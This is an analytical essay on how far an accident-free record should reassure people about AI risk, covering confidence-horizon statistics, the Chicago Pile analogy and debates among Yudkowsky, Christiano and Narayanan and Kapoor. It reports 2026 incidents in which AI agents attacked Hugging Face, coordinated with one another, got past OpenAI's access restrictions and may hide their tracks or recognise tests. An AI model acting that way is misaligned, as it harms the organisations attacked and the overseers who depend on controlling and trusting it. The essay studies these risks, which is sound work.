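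Confidence falls this far because the example assigns no probability to the system never failing. If 10 of the initial 75 percentage points were assigned to that possibility, confidence would level off at about 67 percent. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results suggesting that the problem shrinks when the assessor allows for the possibility that the software has no faults. Their work shows that passing more tests of the same kind may not help once people doubt the tests.

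The record's level of detail also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They find that assessors who use such records conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

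### Confidence for the next stage of deployment

Companies often start using a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how far a company can safely expand. They estimate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the company can be, say, 95 percent confident of no accident. They don't try to prove that the system will be safe for its whole life.

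Suppose an assessor was initially 82 percent confident that a system had no fault that could ever cause an accident, and the system has now run for a year without an accident. Out of 100 such systems, 18 would be faulty. Faulty systems that fail very often will nearly all have failed already, and those that fail very rarely will probably get through the next year too. The risk in the second year is highest when each faulty system has about a 48 percent chance of getting through a year. Then 8 or 9 faulty systems survive the first year and 4 or 5 of them fail in the second, which is about 5 percent of all the systems that survived the first year. The assessor can therefore be 95 percent confident of one more year without an accident.

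The horizon depends heavily on the initial confidence. If that confidence is 92 percent, one quiet year supports 95 percent confidence in five more years of the same operation, but if it is 50 percent, the same record supports 95 percent confidence for only about a fifth of a year.

This assumes the amount of use stays constant. If a car maker adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, the horizon with 92 percent initial confidence shrinks from five years to about a year and a half, because the larger fleet covers the same mileage sooner. In one of the paper's examples, production quadruples after five years and the horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

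Exponential growth has a stronger effect. If the use of an AI model doubled every six months, the horizon at the same initial confidence would settle at about 15 months, however many years passed without an accident, because future use would grow as fast as the record.

The method also needs some initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for the complex machine learning that steers a car on public roads. They suggest using confidence in a very low failure rate instead, though at first this supports predictions only over short periods. A single accident eliminates that confidence. The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

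*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that more researchers now want to apply methods from safety-critical industries to frontier AI. But the condition that nothing changes is hard to meet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that people discover some AI capabilities only after deployment, and that a company building on someone else's model may not control updates to that model. New capabilities can also come from further training or from the software around a model.

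A developer could still use an old model's record if it could show that the new model is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method to changed systems on this basis, using what the assessor can justify about failure rates before and after the change. Near a danger threshold, though, that claim is in doubt. A new model could fail less often than the old one in every ordinary use and still be the first that can cause a catastrophe. Staged deployment would limit how many people can use it before anyone discovers the danger, but the old model's record would not have lowered the next-step risk of building it.

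## Whether the differences make a clean record more worrying or less

How much a clean record should reassure people depends heavily on where they already thought the danger threshold lay, and most of the argument about AI is about that prior belief. Nobody has located a danger threshold for AI. Some people take this as a reason to stop AI development, while others doubt that such a threshold exists.

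### The warm bricks

In their account of Chicago Pile-1 for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people stacking uranium and graphite without knowing what a neutron is. They know only that the bricks are warm and that putting them close together makes their power jump. Two characters argue about whether to keep stacking.

Salviati thinks the jump in power signals a self-reinforcing process, and most mathematical models of such processes explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio replies that every real process runs into a limit. Salviati answers that the limit may be too high to help, since a bullet has a top speed too and still goes through skin. Simplicio then asks why anyone should worry when scientists can't even agree on where the threshold is. Salviati says this "should make you more worried, not less", because the disagreement means nobody understands the bricks yet. He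 wants people to work out the science before they add more bricks.

An example with invented numbers shows why he has a point. Suppose two crews both expect a pile to go critical at layer 56, but the first crew's estimate has a standard error of one layer and the second's has a standard error of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve and each crew will accept a 1 percent chance of reaching the threshold, the first can build 53 layers, while the second has to stop at 32. At layer 50, the first crew has about a one in a billion chance of having already crossed the threshold, and the second has a 27 percent chance.

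The example assumes that both crews have good reason to expect a threshold somewhere near layer 56. AI developers don't even have the second crew's estimate, so they can't calculate where to stop. They also have nothing like the narrow pipes in fissile-material plants. Even if a developer froze its models at today's level, they could become more dangerous when someone gave them new tools or internet access.

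Salviati also suggests that the bricks may be useful only in a narrow range between inert and lethal. This is roughly true of a power reactor, but AI systems have been useful for years without causing a catastrophe. That difference makes Salviati's advice easier to follow, since people who stopped building more capable systems could keep the ones they have.

The size of the first accident matters too. Yudkowsky and Soares excuse Fermi's gamble partly because the worst outcome was a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" and not human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) grades AI accidents by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The accidents in fissile-material plants were low on both scales, which let the industry learn from them. An AI system that had copied itself to computers its developer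 didn't control could score high on persistence before anyone knew how severe the harm would be, and the industry couldn't learn from that accident if it was unable to end it.

### Brains as evidence of a threshold

Salviati has at least seen the bricks heat up. In another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that intelligence has thresholds too. Human and chimpanzee brains both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no special "engineering" module that would explain how they got to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the wiring differs somewhat and that the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but they consider size the main difference. Brains grew a little at a time, but the results came abruptly. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel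 the rest. Someone who waited for visible progress before paying attention would have noticed very late.

A brain three or four times larger is a small step by AI standards. Yudkowsky and Soares give 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for OpenAI's GPT-2, and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 four years later. That is about 1,200 times as many, or roughly five fourfold increases. Developers therefore do take steps large enough to pass a threshold like the human one between one model and the next, but five such steps haven't produced a leap like the human one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI may still lack another ingredient, such as long-term memory, and that things may "click" once someone supplies it. That's possible, but the argument then depends on an unknown ingredient and much less on the similarity of the two brains.

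Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about this for years, has a different objection. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises him as arguing that evolution selects for fitness in the current environment, so intelligence increases only when it happens to help. Chimpanzees were never selected for usefulness in an office or a laboratory, so it isn't surprising that they are useless there. AI developers, however, select for usefulness at every stage. An AI system roughly as far below humans as chimpanzees are should therefore already be worth a good deal, and people would see it coming.

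Experience since Christiano's reply mostly supports him. AI systems still can't do everything an engineer does, yet Anthropic's engineers already report large gains from them. But developers can select only for abilities they think of and can measure, so they could overlook an important one, as evolution did. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticised Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he called the arguments speculative and said writing the critique had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change. The comparison with chimpanzees makes an AI threshold plausible, but it is a single, poorly understood case, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a threshold is.

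### Slightly worse systems come first

Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008 was the economist Robin Hanson. Since then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has become the main defender of a gradual "takeoff", the passage from AI that rivals people to AI that far surpasses them. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will build the worse version first. If the best version would transform the world, one nearly as good would already have started to. By the time anyone had the best system, economies and armies would have been using its predecessors, and people would have met weaker forms of its dangers.

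Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reach a more reassuring conclusion by another route in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being anything like a new species. Such a technology spreads only as fast as people build products around it, retrain workers and change the rules. Narayanan says he expects this to take decades in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

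In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, the pair also call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Nobody can miss a nuclear explosion, and its effects are immediate. By contrast, when OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators announced that AGI had arrived, while others saw only marginal improvements.

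Their safety argument depends on separating capability, which is what a system can do on a task, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on the access people give the system, so if people control that access, no level of capability by itself puts the system beyond human control. The July break-ins fit this only in part, because in the largest one the agents used their skill to find a route that OpenAI had tried to close. Capability and power therefore stay separate only as long as the system can't get past the barriers that limit its access.

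The slow spread of technology also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that no single failure is fatal. They also make an exception for AI that improves AI. In 2025 they wrote that it might cause some sudden effects and that the world needs early warning systems for it. Narayanan repeated the exception to AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

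Even a gradual takeoff could be very fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the economy now grows at about 3 percent and needs more than twenty years to double. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow less than a year later. Soviet plants took about 15 years after their first criticality accident to replace nearly all their dangerous vessels, so repairs at that pace would be far from finished when Davidson's transition ended.

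### Clay bricks and uranium bricks

Critics can object that Salviati's argument would also have been a reason to stop electricity, vaccines and the internet, because nobody could have calculated all their dangers beforehand. If stopping them would have been a mistake, the critics can conclude, then not knowing where a threshold lies can't be a good enough reason to stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar objection. They think that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet demonstrated need a stronger justification than others, and a stronger one still if they fall on companies that aren't themselves doing the harm or bypass the normal process of making law. They also point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors and even military action, although enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since its core methods are widely known.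 This is a good reason to think that stopping would be difficult, but it isn't evidence for or against a threshold.

Salviati can answer the objection by pointing out that the people in the dialogue have seen warm bricks make one another warmer. Their ignorance of where the process runs away is alarming only because they have this positive evidence that it feeds on itself. A bricklayer can't calculate the height at which a stack of clay bricks will explode either, but doesn't worry, because clay bricks don't get hotter when someone piles them up.

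So someone who warns about a sharp AI threshold needs to show that AI behaves like the warm bricks. They can do this fairly well for AI that improves AI, since AI systems already speed up AI research, though probably not yet enough for the effect to sustain itself. The attack on Hugging Face also involved a little feedback, as the agents' discoveries drew in others.

Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks may be just as dangerous, but nobody has found a self-reinforcing process in either that would justify treating ignorance of the threshold the way Salviati does. The reasons for caution there are the ordinary ones, such as how many people could be hurt and how well the defences work.

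Salviati's other evidence is that many leading scientists are worried, and the same is true in AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Expert worry is a good reason to investigate, but it adds much less evidence once we know the reasons behind it.

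### Warnings in 2026

The case for less worry assumes that warnings will arrive before a catastrophe, and that someone will see them, recognise them as warnings and respond effectively. The incidents of 2026 tested these assumptions.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think their position mostly held up. They count the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis" because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. They also acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still building and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI abilities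 could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

By Bayes' rule, if a year without incidents lowers the odds that agents are dangerous, a year with incidents has to raise them. The July attacks can raise those odds and still support the continuity hypothesis, which is about how the danger arrives, because they can also make it more likely that the danger comes in small doses first. So it can be consistent to find some good news in both quiet years and bad ones. Likewise, pessimists who became more worried after July should concede that a quiet July would have made them at least slightly less worried.

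The warnings were visible but easy to misread. An internal team at OpenAI saw the first signs in May. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in July and called the FBI. It became clear only later that the intruders were AI agents. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 69 days after their first known message to one another. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete grows by about 40 percent in that time, so even a gradual increase in danger can outpace a response that slow.

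Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees the attack as evidence of a huge blind spot in AI policy in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She wrote with hindsight, but in February the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) had already cautioned that people would probably lose control of an AI system "gradually, and then suddenly", without obvious warning signs. A general expectation of trouble didn't help OpenAI's staff recognise the messages in May as the start of it.

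Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of seeing a warning, the same chance of recognising it if they see it, and the same chance of responding well if they recognise it. Then only about half of all warnings lead to a good response. Three independent warnings would still give an 88 percent chance of at least one good response, which is the gradualist's best hope. But warnings at one company aren't independent, because the same staff and habits can cause it to miss all of them, and OpenAI missed signs in both May and early July.

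The response after July was much stronger and included pauses in training and delayed releases. Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods, such as isolating and monitoring agents, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Six days after they published, another OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions. That could mean the company is still learning to use known methods, or that the methods fall behind as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem.

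The known incidents also involve only agents that people caught. Agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the record, so the clumsiness of the known ones shows little about whether others are better at hiding. Warnings are most reliable while systems are bad at concealment, and systems may get better at it.

### Christiano's change of mind

The most interesting response to the incidents came from Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the American government. On 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also received a seat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

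Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, writes that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He attributes the change to the recent pace of AI progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. OpenAI has said it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years. He thinks the feedback that follows might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence "very uncertain". In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

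His other reason is about propensities, or what agents tend to do. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and researchers have long suspected that this could teach agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano says public evidence from recent incidents suggests that this is more than a theoretical possibility. The incidents gave him evidence about propensities that no clean record or capability score could have supplied.

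Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. He doesn't say in his statement that he now agrees with Yudkowsky, though a reader could easily conclude that he does. He never mentions a hidden threshold, argues from nuclear physics, or retracts the claim that slightly worse systems come first. He still thinks developers can do a great deal on their own, by slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence about risks, but he believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take international coordination.

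Even so, the scenario he describes is hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he defined in 2018. If AI research became fully automatic within two years and superintelligent systems followed six months later, the world economy probably wouldn't have had time to complete a four-year doubling first. He doesn't discuss this. The simplest reading is that he still expects continuous progress but now gives more weight to the possibility that it will be too fast for people to adapt, which is the weakness Alexander illustrated with Everest.

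Christiano puts the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but warns that these are subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model. On these numbers, if the first year passed safely, the risk over the following two would be about 11 percent, or nearly 6 percent a year. Another safe year would therefore not make the year after it look safer, because he expects the systems to change, and a record from weaker systems is little evidence about stronger ones.

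His new position makes it harder to judge how much weight to give the statement. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he posted it, thought he was writing more softly because he is now a director. He also has some reason to stress the urgency, since he is explaining why he joined a safety committee. Neither possibility affects his arguments, which anyone can check against the evidence on research automation and the July incidents.

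### Evidence from AI itself

Perhaps the differences between uranium and AI make a clean record neither more worrying nor less. A threshold that nobody has located may be close, far away or nonexistent. If danger rises gradually, people get warnings but have no clear point at which to stop. Because the danger depends on the AI system's behaviour, a developer might reduce it without giving up any capability, but would have to trust tests that the system may recognise as tests. Each difference weakens the comparison without showing what to believe instead.

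On this view, the pile proves only that a smooth change in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another. That matters particularly for anyone reassured by smooth charts of AI progress, but it doesn't establish how likely an abrupt change is with AI. The comparison with electricity has the same weakness. AI can be unlike a bomb without being like a power grid, and some AI systems have looked for ways around their operators' restrictions, which power grids don't do.

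This seems the soundest of the three positions on the analogy itself, but it doesn't make the two sides cancel out. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a pessimist who puts the next-step risk at 10 percent and an optimist who puts it at 0.1 percent. They should estimate the risk at about 5 percent, which is half the pessimist's figure and fifty times the optimist's. Similarly, nearly all the risk in Strigini's airliner example came from the few bad models. To lower their estimate to 0.2 percent, the same person would need to be about 99 percent confident that the optimist is right, and an argument about uranium or electricity can't justify that much confidence. It can't justify giving the pessimist equal weight either, because the objection about clay bricks would apply again.

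The two sides agree more on where to look for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor name AI that improves AI as the development that could break their framework, and Christiano expects it to be the main source of danger in the next few years. Both would therefore learn from the same measurements, such as how much research AI systems do without help and how much each new model speeds up work on its successor. Most of these measurements currently come from the developers, though Christiano says the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".
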